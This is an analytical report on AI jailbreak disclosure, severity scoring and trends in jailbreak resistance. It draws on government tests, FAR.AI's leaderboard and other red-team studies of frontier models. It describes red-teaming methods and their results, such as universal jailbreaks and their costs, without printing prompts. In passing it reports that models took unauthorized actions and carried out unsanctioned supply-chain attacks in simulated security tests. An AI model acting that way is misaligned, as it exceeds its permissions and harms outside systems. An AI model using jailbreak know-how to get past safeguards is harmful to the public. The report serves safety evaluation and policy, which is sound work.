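David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then reluctantly imposed export controls, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a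 senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in its response.

Anthropic had given a good reason to act quickly. It had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking to release to the public, so Fable 5's safeguards had to keep the public from using those abilities. If researchers could find one gap within three days, someone else might soon find a worse one. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable.

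But the government had other reasons for concern. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarize. Anthropic had given access to an earlier Mythos model to about 50 more organizations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used Amazon's jailbreak, but it could not establish why they suspected this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

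0DIN attributes the suspension to a viral jailbreak by Pliny the Liberator, but most reporting on the decision points to Amazon's findings.

### Anthropic's account

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. It argued that if every company had to recall models for this reason, almost all new releases would stop.

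The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. A source familiar with the company says it had 90 minutes to comply and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials told Politico that they had been "begging them for hours". Both accounts could be right if the 90-minute deadline followed a day of calls.

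Anthropic then checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. It found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those results are right, the Amazon researchers got very little from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. They might have got more with harder tasks. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that the researchers used published code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted themselves. That test can't show whether the same method would help Fable 5 find flaws that no other model can.

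Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, seems to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report before the controls took effect. According to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic provided the report, though Moussouris said the company wasn't paying for the opinion. Fable 5 had refused one version of the task and helped with another, and the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and didn't think it was a bypass.

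Dozens of security experts signed an open letter making similar points, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signers know from daily work what AI models can do, but Moussouris acknowledged that they hadn't read Amazon's report, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm its contents.

Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. But Moussouris's second prediction was right, because the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

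Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This praise is more credible because CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls. However, Anthropic's one-sentence summary doesn't include the number of attempts or how many succeeded.

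Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which is probably impossible. In the same month, Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The proof does not establish how long an attacker would need to find a working prompt or how much harm it would do.

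### What each party had at stake

Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to go public, so it had a strong financial incentive to describe the jailbreak as minor.

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had responded by labeling the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the decision. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports closer scrutiny of AI, questioned whether the decision was based on objective security concerns.

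Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so it stood to lose money from a suspension. But it also develops competing models, and it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with governments, which it says often ask for its advice on security risks. It is unclear whether officials had asked for the tests or whether Jassy expected them to react so strongly. Given the size of the investment, it seems unlikely that Amazon was trying to get the model withdrawn.

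### How the stakes changed

A single report can now cost a company far more than the fix. If a suspension would cost $500 million in lost sales, classing a report as serious has an expected cost of $10 million even if it makes a suspension only two percentage points more likely. That is hundreds of times the $15,000 Anthropic once offered for a universal jailbreak. The risk of suspension greatly strengthens companies' existing incentive to play down findings.

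The change could also affect who reports problems to the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the case might discourage AI companies from being transparent with officials. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". Another investor or customer that found a jailbreak might now tell only the developer, while a competitor might be more eager to tell the government.

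The threat may be weaker than it looks. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the laws it relied on weren't designed for AI models that people use over the internet. But a company with 90 minutes to comply can't wait for a court to decide.

A company also has more reason to be open, because it would rather hear about a jailbreak from whoever found it than from the Commerce Department. It may also want to show officials that it has a process for handling reports. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and the chance to test new safeguards. The law firm Steptoe describes such commitments as conditions of the model's return. They should keep officials better informed, but they don't require Anthropic or the government to publish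 anything.

Outsiders gained more from a new program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, which Anthropic announced on the day the controls ended. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers may warn other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic still keeps findings from its biological weapons bounty secret.

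Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, and the timing supports that explanation. But there is also a safety reason to treat the two areas differently, because software defenders can use a published method to find and fix flaws, while hardly anyone has a good use for a method that gets a model to explain biological weapons. The cybersecurity program pays nothing, so it may appeal more to people who want public credit than to people with a valuable jailbreak to sell.

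It is harder to tell how the case affected independent jailbreakers. In June, Pliny published a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, which Anthropic disputed. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) nevertheless recorded it as a success. In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it. That claim remains untested, so it shouldn't count as evidence that a model's safeguards failed. If it is true, the public record is missing an important successful jailbreak.

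### A scale for severity

In June, neither side could cite an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

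The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can't lower that level but can raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

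The same rules can be applied to the imaginary library chatbot that mustn't reveal how novels end. Suppose readers find three jailbreaks.

| | Endings already printed in reference books | Ending of one unpublished manuscript | Endings of all unpublished manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | Highest | Highest |
| Breadth | Not scored | Zero | Highest |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Low: many retries | Highest: works the first time |
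| Discoverability | Not scored | Zero: only the librarian knows | Highest: posted online |
| Provisional level | CJS-0 | In between | CJS-4 |

As with Log4Shell, a jailbreak's level can fall over time. The second jailbreak would become CJS-0 if a newspaper printed the manuscript's ending. This makes sense for deciding which problem to fix first, but it makes the scale a poor measure of jailbreak resistance, because many jailbreaks will drop to lower levels as freely available AI models improve, even if nobody improves the safeguards.

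Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its main criticism of CVSS is that a score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or what the affected system can reach. It argues that the same is true of jailbreaks. A jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems.

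The newsletter also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies it grades, and would prefer that an independent body, such as the security non-profit OWASP, run it. Its author helped found OWASP's scoring project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but Anthropic also belongs to that project.

### Does "capability gain" hide serious findings?

Anthropic's main defense in June was that other models could do the same thing. By that reasoning, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero for capability gain, and at zero the other three scores wouldn't matter. Anthropic wrote its draft just after a dispute in which this criterion would have helped the company. That timing is a reason to examine carefully how a developer could misuse the criterion.

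A developer could understate capability gain by testing a jailbreak only on easy tasks. If a weaker model can also do those tasks, the gain looks like zero, although the stronger model might have done much more. Amazon's test used known and planted flaws, so it doesn't rule out this possibility.

The choice of comparison matters as well. The draft counts other AI models as existing tools, but doesn't make clear whether a competitor's model counts if an attacker would have to jailbreak it first. Suppose three companies' models can all write the same harmful program once jailbroken. Each company could point to the other two and score its own jailbreak as zero. Fixing any one model would achieve little, but fixing all three would take the ability away from attackers. (Anthropic said that other models found the flaws in Amazon's test without needing a jailbreak, so this objection doesn't apply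 there.)

A third weakness is that the top score goes to help that would speed up an expert. A jailbreak that lets thousands of beginners do what experts already can might get a low score and still cause a lot of harm.

Despite these problems, some version of the criterion seems necessary. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin. If every way around a block counted as a serious jailbreak, the most cautious developer would have the largest number of serious jailbreaks and could improve its record by blocking less. Requiring a capability gain also excludes the empty answers that inflate many academic results.

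The risk of understatement would be much smaller if developers reported separately whether someone got past the safeguards and how much that person gained. They should also name the models and tasks they use for comparison. Anthropic named its eight comparison models, but outsiders would need Amazon's test material to repeat the check.

### Proposed rules for reporting

A good scale is useful only if people hear about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose several changes to how researchers and companies handle reports, and say that CNAS, SecureBio and others have made overlapping proposals. The table compares the main options. Two of them, legal protection for researchers and publication of failed attempts, go somewhat further than Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend.

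| Rule | Bias it would reduce | Danger or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time-limited embargoes | Companies can keep successful jailbreaks secret forever | A jailbreak may still work when the embargo ends |
| Published rubrics | Companies can grade embarrassing findings as minor | Experts' time; researchers may chase whatever scores highest |
| Third-party clearinghouse | The company at fault decides what becomes public | A store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves |
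| FLARE-AI, a reporting tool | Reports get lost or reach only one company | Companies can ignore it; poor reports may flood in |
| Legal protection for researchers | Cautious researchers stay silent | Attackers may pose as researchers |
| Publication of attempts and repair times | Readers see successes without the denominator | Record-keeping; attackers learn who is slow to fix problems |

Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, researchers could describe a jailbreak in general terms once the company had fixed it or an embargo had run out, and could tell governments and other affected companies sooner. Non-disclosure agreements would continue to cover harmful answers and full prompts. The general descriptions would fill much of the gap in the public record at little risk, although even they may give attackers a hint.

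They also want each company to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert to apply. Ideally, researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and a company could overrule that expert only with its leaders' approval. The company would include the number of overrides in its published statistics. A company could still write a lenient rubric, but readers would be able to see it.

A clearinghouse would go further by taking the grading away from developers. It would check submitters' identities, notify every affected company at once, coordinate the repair and later help the researcher publish. Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University began handling reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that AI companies pay the bounties. Anderson's experience with seller-funded product evaluations suggests that the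 clearinghouse might become as lenient as the companies if they could withdraw their money whenever they disliked a grade.

FLARE-AI is a small step in this direction. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released the open-source tool in July 2026 to send reports of AI flaws into the CERT center's existing process. It would have given Barton-Cooper another way to report the SpaceXAI jailbreak. But the project is at an early stage and relies on companies' willingness to take part.

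Some researchers don't report jailbreaks because they fear the consequences. Testing for harmful answers usually breaks a company's terms of use, and the company's promises not to punish security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. A company could extend that protection to anyone who reports promptly, collects no more harmful material than necessary and doesn't pass it on. Those conditions would exclude most people with bad intentions, but the company would still have to judge who had met them, and some researchers might not trust it to be fair.

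The last rule in the table would be the most useful for judging jailbreak resistance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish how many jailbreaks each model has, how serious they are and how long they take to fix, but don't mention failed attempts. If testers found ten universal jailbreaks of one model in 20,000 hours and two of another in 400 hours, the first model would have five times as many jailbreaks on record, even though each took ten times as long to find on average.

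Average repair times can also mislead. If a company fixes eight jailbreaks in five days each and leaves two open for 200 days, it can truthfully report an average of five days by counting only finished repairs. It should therefore publish how many reports are still open and for how long. Readers would also need its false-alarm rate to see whether it closed reports by blocking more harmless requests.

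AI companies could fairly easily publish the attempts made in their own testing programs, since they already log them. A clearinghouse would have to ask independent jailbreakers to estimate the hours they spent, and people who spent a week and found nothing would still have little reason to report it.

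## What do repeated independent tests show about the trend?

To find out whether jailbreak resistance is improving, testers have to measure several models the same way. AI companies can do this with their own models, but they change their tests too often for outsiders to follow the results. A few outside groups have published tests that cover more than one model or version. These groups mostly agree that some models are much harder to jailbreak than others, but their tests provide much less evidence about change over time.

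### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known evidence of improvement comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported in December 2025 that the time needed to jailbreak leading systems rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two systems released six months apart. Over two years, the institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested.

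In both of the institute's tests, the expert was looking for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. But the one used on the older system was already public, so the fortyfold figure compares the time needed to apply someone else's work with the time needed to develop a jailbreak from scratch. The newer system does take an attacker longer to break, but that could change quickly. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes until the developer fixed the vulnerability.

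The institute didn't name the two systems or say whether the same company made both. Jailbreak resistance varies widely between companies. Davies, who works on the institute's tests, said in 2025 that some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, a tenfold difference between models of roughly the same age. If the two systems in the fortyfold comparison came from different companies, much of the gap could reflect differences between the companies rather than change over time.

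Resistance also varied by subject. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have built extra filters for biology, and they can block more requests in subjects that few people have innocent reasons to ask about. The institute found that even within a single subject, some systems answered certain forbidden requests without any jailbreak.

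Progress was slowest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can switch off the filters on their own copy of a model and cheaply undo its refusal training. The developer can't fix a copy that someone has already downloaded.

News coverage sometimes left out these limits. A summary by MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that testers took 40 times longer to break into models than they had two years earlier. The institute's comparison covered only two systems, released six months apart, in one of the most heavily defended subjects.

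### Newer results from government testers

As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no second trends report. The institute's more recent jailbreak results are for single models and mostly cover cybersecurity, so they don't extend the biology comparison.

In spring 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It then tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to the public in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to block them. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, without seeming to make the model less competent. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before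 launch, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

OpenAI had already spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks to find weaknesses, and four private organizations had tested the safeguards for over a month. With the best universal jailbreak from the automated search, the model initially solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI made changes. This shows that OpenAI can fix a jailbreak it knows about, but the institute's results suggest that many others remained.

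The change from "more than seven hours" to "within hours" doesn't show a step back, because one result is for cybersecurity and the other for biology. The institute also had a lot of inside information about GPT-5.6 that ordinary attackers can't see. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations, and it could see immediately how the filters had classified each message.

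It is also unclear whether GPT-5.6 was harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5, because the system card gives no times for either model. In OpenAI's own test of how well the models refuse harmful requests without the filters, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as resistant as GPT-5.5.

OpenAI says its next model, GPT-6 Astra, is far more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol. AISI had access to Astra before its release, but *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examines whether the model would attack outside systems on its own initiative during a simulated security test, not its resistance to jailbreaks. AISI switched off the cybersecurity filters for this test. The evidence that Astra is harder to jailbreak therefore still comes mainly from OpenAI.

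### How much does it cost to find a jailbreak?

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard gives a clearer comparison between companies. Timm and colleagues counted universal jailbreaks, which had to work on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five subjects, and estimated how much someone with their software would have to spend to find one.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
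|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The attacks combined 67 known building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. To save money, the team tested each combination in up to three rounds. They first tried it on eight requests in each subject. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a subject, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. The first round required 240,000 prompts for the four models (1,500 combinations × 40 requests × 4). The shortcut probably missed few universal jailbreaks, since a combination that works 75% of the time has less than a 3% chance of failing the first round.

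About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those designed by one experienced red-teamer. A skilled attacker with the same software would probably spend less than $58. An attacker without it would first have to build something similar, a cost the estimate leaves out.

FAR.AI emphasizes that the cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models, but part of that range may have little to do with safeguards. About one random combination in 16 worked on Grok 4.5. For Fable 5 and Sol, the upper limit is 0.3%, or about one in 330. These rates differ by at least twentyfold, while the dollar costs differ by at least 240-fold. The rest of the cost gap must come from other parts of the calculation, probably including what each company charges for its model. If so, a company that halved its prices would make its model look easier to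 break without changing the safeguards. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of estimating the cost give different amounts but the same ranking.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that got harmful information "across every domain we tested". This seems to conflict with the technical report, where $58 is the cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one subject. None of the 500 expert-designed combinations was a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology.

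The zero for biology may be too low. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judges against human labels and found that the judges missed about 24% of real successes overall and about a third in biology. At the biology rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would be expected to score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judges' mistakes must vary from one jailbreak to another, since ten combinations passed the threshold for biology on an earlier version of Grok. False alarms were much rarer, at 2.3%, so the high counts for Grok and Gemini are probably not exaggerated.

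The team didn't test the four models under exactly the same conditions. In the first round, for example, it ran Fable 5 and Sol at medium reasoning but Grok and Gemini at the highest level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put Fable 5 and Sol, the two models that did best, at a disadvantage.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Sol in the same month that OpenAI's system card described universal jailbreaks in every round of government testing. Both results can be correct. FAR.AI tested Sol a few days after its public release, when OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks reported by the government institute. FAR.AI also had no inside information and did not test attacks that adapt to their target. Together, the results show that Sol resists a wide range of recycled attacks but that well-informed experts can still find new ones.

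### Do newer versions do better than older ones?

About two weeks earlier, FAR.AI had tested older models from three of the companies. It found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and none for their successors. The newer models may be harder to jailbreak, but this test couldn't show an improvement because it was already too easy for the older ones.

Grok's results were mixed. Ten of the expert-designed combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 was as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3, or nearly so, or easier, and random search found more universal jailbreaks of it overall. SpaceXAI may have strengthened its defenses for biology alone, which would fit the uneven protection the UK institute found. But because the judges missed many successes in biology, the fall from ten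 to zero may overstate the improvement.

These comparisons are between consecutive versions. Over a longer period, Timm and colleagues report that recent tests by their own team and others found the safeguards of the strongest models "much more robust" than those of earlier ones. They credit more than a year of work on layered defenses, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. Their account is useful because they have attacked the systems themselves, but the leaderboard includes no results for models that old.

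Other developers have made much less progress. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request when asked directly. But a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, worked almost every time. The jailbroken model was nearly as competent as usual.

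The team used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added filters. V4-Pro could be more resistant than V3.2 in general, since DeepSeek may have fixed many other weaknesses while leaving this one. But if a public jailbreak still works in a developer's next version, other improvements will do little to slow an attacker who knows about it.

The same model looked much more resistant on a standard benchmark. The cloud company Ubicloud tested it with two well-known automated attacks from a published collection and scored its jailbreak resistance at 93.5 out of 100. Someone comparing that score with an older model's might see progress, even though a stranger's 15-minute jailbreak worked every time.

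Franco (2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with four families of automated attack and put every apparent success through a second round of judging. Franco concluded that even the most thoroughly tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is compatible with FAR.AI's result for the same two models, because the two studies measured different things. Franco counted successes on individual requests across ten categories of harm, while FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that worked on most requests in a few of the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic has concentrated its strongest filters on some of those subjects, so its models could resist universal jailbreaks there and still give many harmful answers elsewhere.

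Newer models are usually more capable, but capability seems to explain little of their resistance to attacks, contrary to what some researchers once expected. The UK institute compared how well models resisted attacks from a public competition with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies called GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and the competition covered AI agents in particular. Still, the finding suggests that companies can't rely on models becoming safer just because they become more capable. A more capable model can be easier to exploit if it can interpret a disguised request that a weaker monitoring system fails to detect. The institute attributes most of the progress to the effort companies put into their safeguards.

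### Tests that could show a trend

A long-running benchmark would help show the trend if its organizers kept testing new models in the same way. The closest thing so far may be Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how well 54 models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. The company takes attacks from its public competitions, keeps the test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and says it publishes every result.

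In November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt for chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, Gemini's figure was 6.2%. These figures measure single attempts, while FAR.AI's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro count reusable jailbreaks, so comparing them can't establish that Google has solved its problem. Gray Swan could show whether Google has improved by running both Gemini models through its own test. Like other vendors, Gray Swan makes money from security testing, but using a fixed test for all developers leaves it less room to choose which results to publicize.

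MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, is working on a more formal standard. Its Jailbreak 0.7 release sorts attacks by how they work and sets rules for building a repeatable test. It is explicitly not a benchmark release and contains no model scores, so it can't yet show a trend. Its rules should make later comparisons more reliable by helping testers tell whether they used the same mix of attacks.

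The earlier MLCommons version, 0.5, did measure resistance. It calculated what it called the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of acceptable answers normally − share of acceptable answers under attack.

The gap between a model's normal score and its score under attack isolates the damage that jailbreaks do, but it can make a model that is unsafe to begin with look better. If one model gives acceptable answers 98% of the time normally and 78% under attack, its gap is 20 points. If another does so 60% of the time normally and 55% under attack, its gap is only 5 points, although it is more dangerous in both conditions. A shrinking gap is therefore an improvement only if the score under attack is also rising.

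The table below sets out what the tests show about the best models, the weakest models and change over time.

| Test | Best models | Weakest models | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, trends report | Universal jailbreak for biology after more than seven hours | Basic public jailbreaks worked | Fortyfold rise in expert time between two systems |
| Institute's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours for GPT-5.6 | Not covered | No comparable times |
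| Timm and colleagues, leaderboard | No universal jailbreaks found | $58 to find one for Grok 4.5 | None visible for Anthropic or OpenAI; mixed for Grok |
| Struppek and colleagues, DeepSeek | Not covered | Attacks worked 98% to 100% of the time | A jailbreak for the previous model still worked |
| Franco, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Still breakable on individual requests | Not covered | Both versions were breakable |
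| Gray Swan, tracker | 1.4% per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons | Covers 54 models | Could show a trend if the test stays the same |

The public benefits less from progress on the best-protected models while others remain easy to jailbreak. Someone who can't jailbreak Fable 5 can try Grok or DeepSeek instead, so strong safeguards on one model help only if the alternatives are less capable. The UK institute argues that safeguards on the most capable models are still worth having because they may give society months or years to prepare before weaker developers can offer the same dangerous abilities.

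### What the testers choose, and what they can't see

Outside testers don't have the same reasons as AI companies to hide a failure, but their results are selective too. The UK institute names no models in its trend results and says it doesn't aim to compare developers, so nobody outside can repeat the fortyfold comparison or check whether the institute picked a typical pair. Anonymity probably helps the institute keep its access to unreleased models. The institute still reported that it had broken every system it tested, a result the companies would have been unlikely to advertise.

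That access depends on the companies. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, September 2026) summarized a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, and weeks earlier had reported that the model took unauthorized actions during a security test. The reporting does not show that this led to Anthropic's decision. The institute could still test Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, as an ordinary customer, but it could not find problems before launch. A company that can decline a test can also leave a gap in the record when the result would be embarrassing.

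Testers also get better over time, even when their access stays the same. Anthropic described in 2025 how American and British government testers built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. Davies says attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress. Companies may also give testers more help than before, as OpenAI did when it offered its private testers "unprecedented access" to the workings of GPT-5.6's safeguards. If this year's model takes five hours to jailbreak and last year's also took five, the safeguards may still have improved a lot, because this year's testers had better tools and more information.

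FAR.AI used the access that any paying customer can get and needed no inside information from the companies. It held back some of its attacks to keep them away from criminals and make it harder for developers to prepare for the test, so the leaderboard leaves out some attacks that FAR.AI already knows how to carry out. Before publication, the team gave the companies an unredacted report so they could correct factual errors and fix weaknesses. Governments and established security researchers can ask for a copy.

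FAR.AI also does red-teaming work for leading AI companies, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. This work could affect the ranking even if FAR.AI is completely fair, because a company that had hired it would probably have already fixed many of the weaknesses FAR.AI's testers know how to find. That company's model might then do better on the leaderboard than against an unfamiliar attacker. The UK institute's results are a useful check because they show that GPT-5.6 was vulnerable to attacks the leaderboard didn't include.

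The US government may hold the largest set of unpublished results. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that the government could assess its abilities. They report in *AISN #79* (2026) that by August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it. The government does publish some findings. In July, its testing center, CAISI, and the UK institute released a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but it did not cover how well the model's safeguards hold. CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June suspension, but the public has only Anthropic's one-sentence summary of those tests.

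## How can an observer estimate the trend from an incomplete record?

The number of published jailbreaks depends on how many attempts people make, how often an attempt works, and how often a success becomes public. For attempts of one kind on one model,

expected published successes = N × p × q,

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q is the chance that a success becomes public.

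Suppose every success becomes public, so q = 1, and two successive years go like this.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 400 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 5% |
| Expected published successes | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that nobody succeeds | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 800 million |

The number of reports doubles even though an attempt is only a tenth as likely to work. Someone almost certainly broke the model in each year, so knowing that it was broken doesn't help an observer tell which year's model was harder to break.

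Changes in q can also mislead. If half of the second year's successes went to bug bounties with non-disclosure agreements, readers would see ten reports each year and might conclude that nothing had changed.

Published failures would help a lot, even if most failures stayed private. Suppose people publish one failure in 20. The record then contains ten successes and, on average, half a failure from the first year, and 20 successes and 19 failures from the second. The published success rates are about 95% and 51%, far above the true 50% and 5%. But the number of successes per failure falls nineteenfold both in the published record (from 20 to about 1.05) and in reality (from 1 to about 0.05).

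Selection of this kind, also called publication bias, is heavy in both years of the example, but it is constant, so it distorts the levels without changing the trend. The real record contains few failures, and bounty agreements and new reporting channels have probably changed which successes become public, so its trend may be distorted as well.

### Rerunning the same attacks

Running a fixed list of attacks on each new model requires the least data. The tester controls the number of attempts and can publish every result, so the estimate doesn't depend on N or q.

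Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using the same 200 harmful goals. On average, the attacks succeeded 59% of the time against OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 17% of the time against its newer o1-mini. One attack's success rate fell from 95% to zero, while another's only fell from 83% to 69%. Xu and colleagues call the change between generations a "qualitative leap". But the attacks succeeded 62% of the time against Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so only some developers' new models show this leap.

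The 200 goals came from HarmBench, a public benchmark released in early 2024, so developers of later models could have trained on them. Xu and colleagues checked for this by writing new goals that overlapped little with the benchmark. Averaged over the 13 attacks, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 46% on the new goals and o1-mini's was 26%, so the gap between them shrank from 42 points to 20. Part of the shrinkage came from a fall in GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate. That model is too old to have trained on HarmBench, so the new goals must have been easier for it to refuse. But o1-mini's rate rose, as it would if the model had trained on the old goals. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on both sets.

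Xu and colleagues also trained an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HarmBench. Its average rate fell from 56% to 36%, about halfway to o1-mini's. This experiment's results on the new goals are less reliable, because all 13 figures for the retrained model are identical to those for a different model on HarmBench, probably because of a copying error. They conclude that exposure to the benchmark can't explain all of the improvement. That seems right, but exposure could explain a good deal of it.

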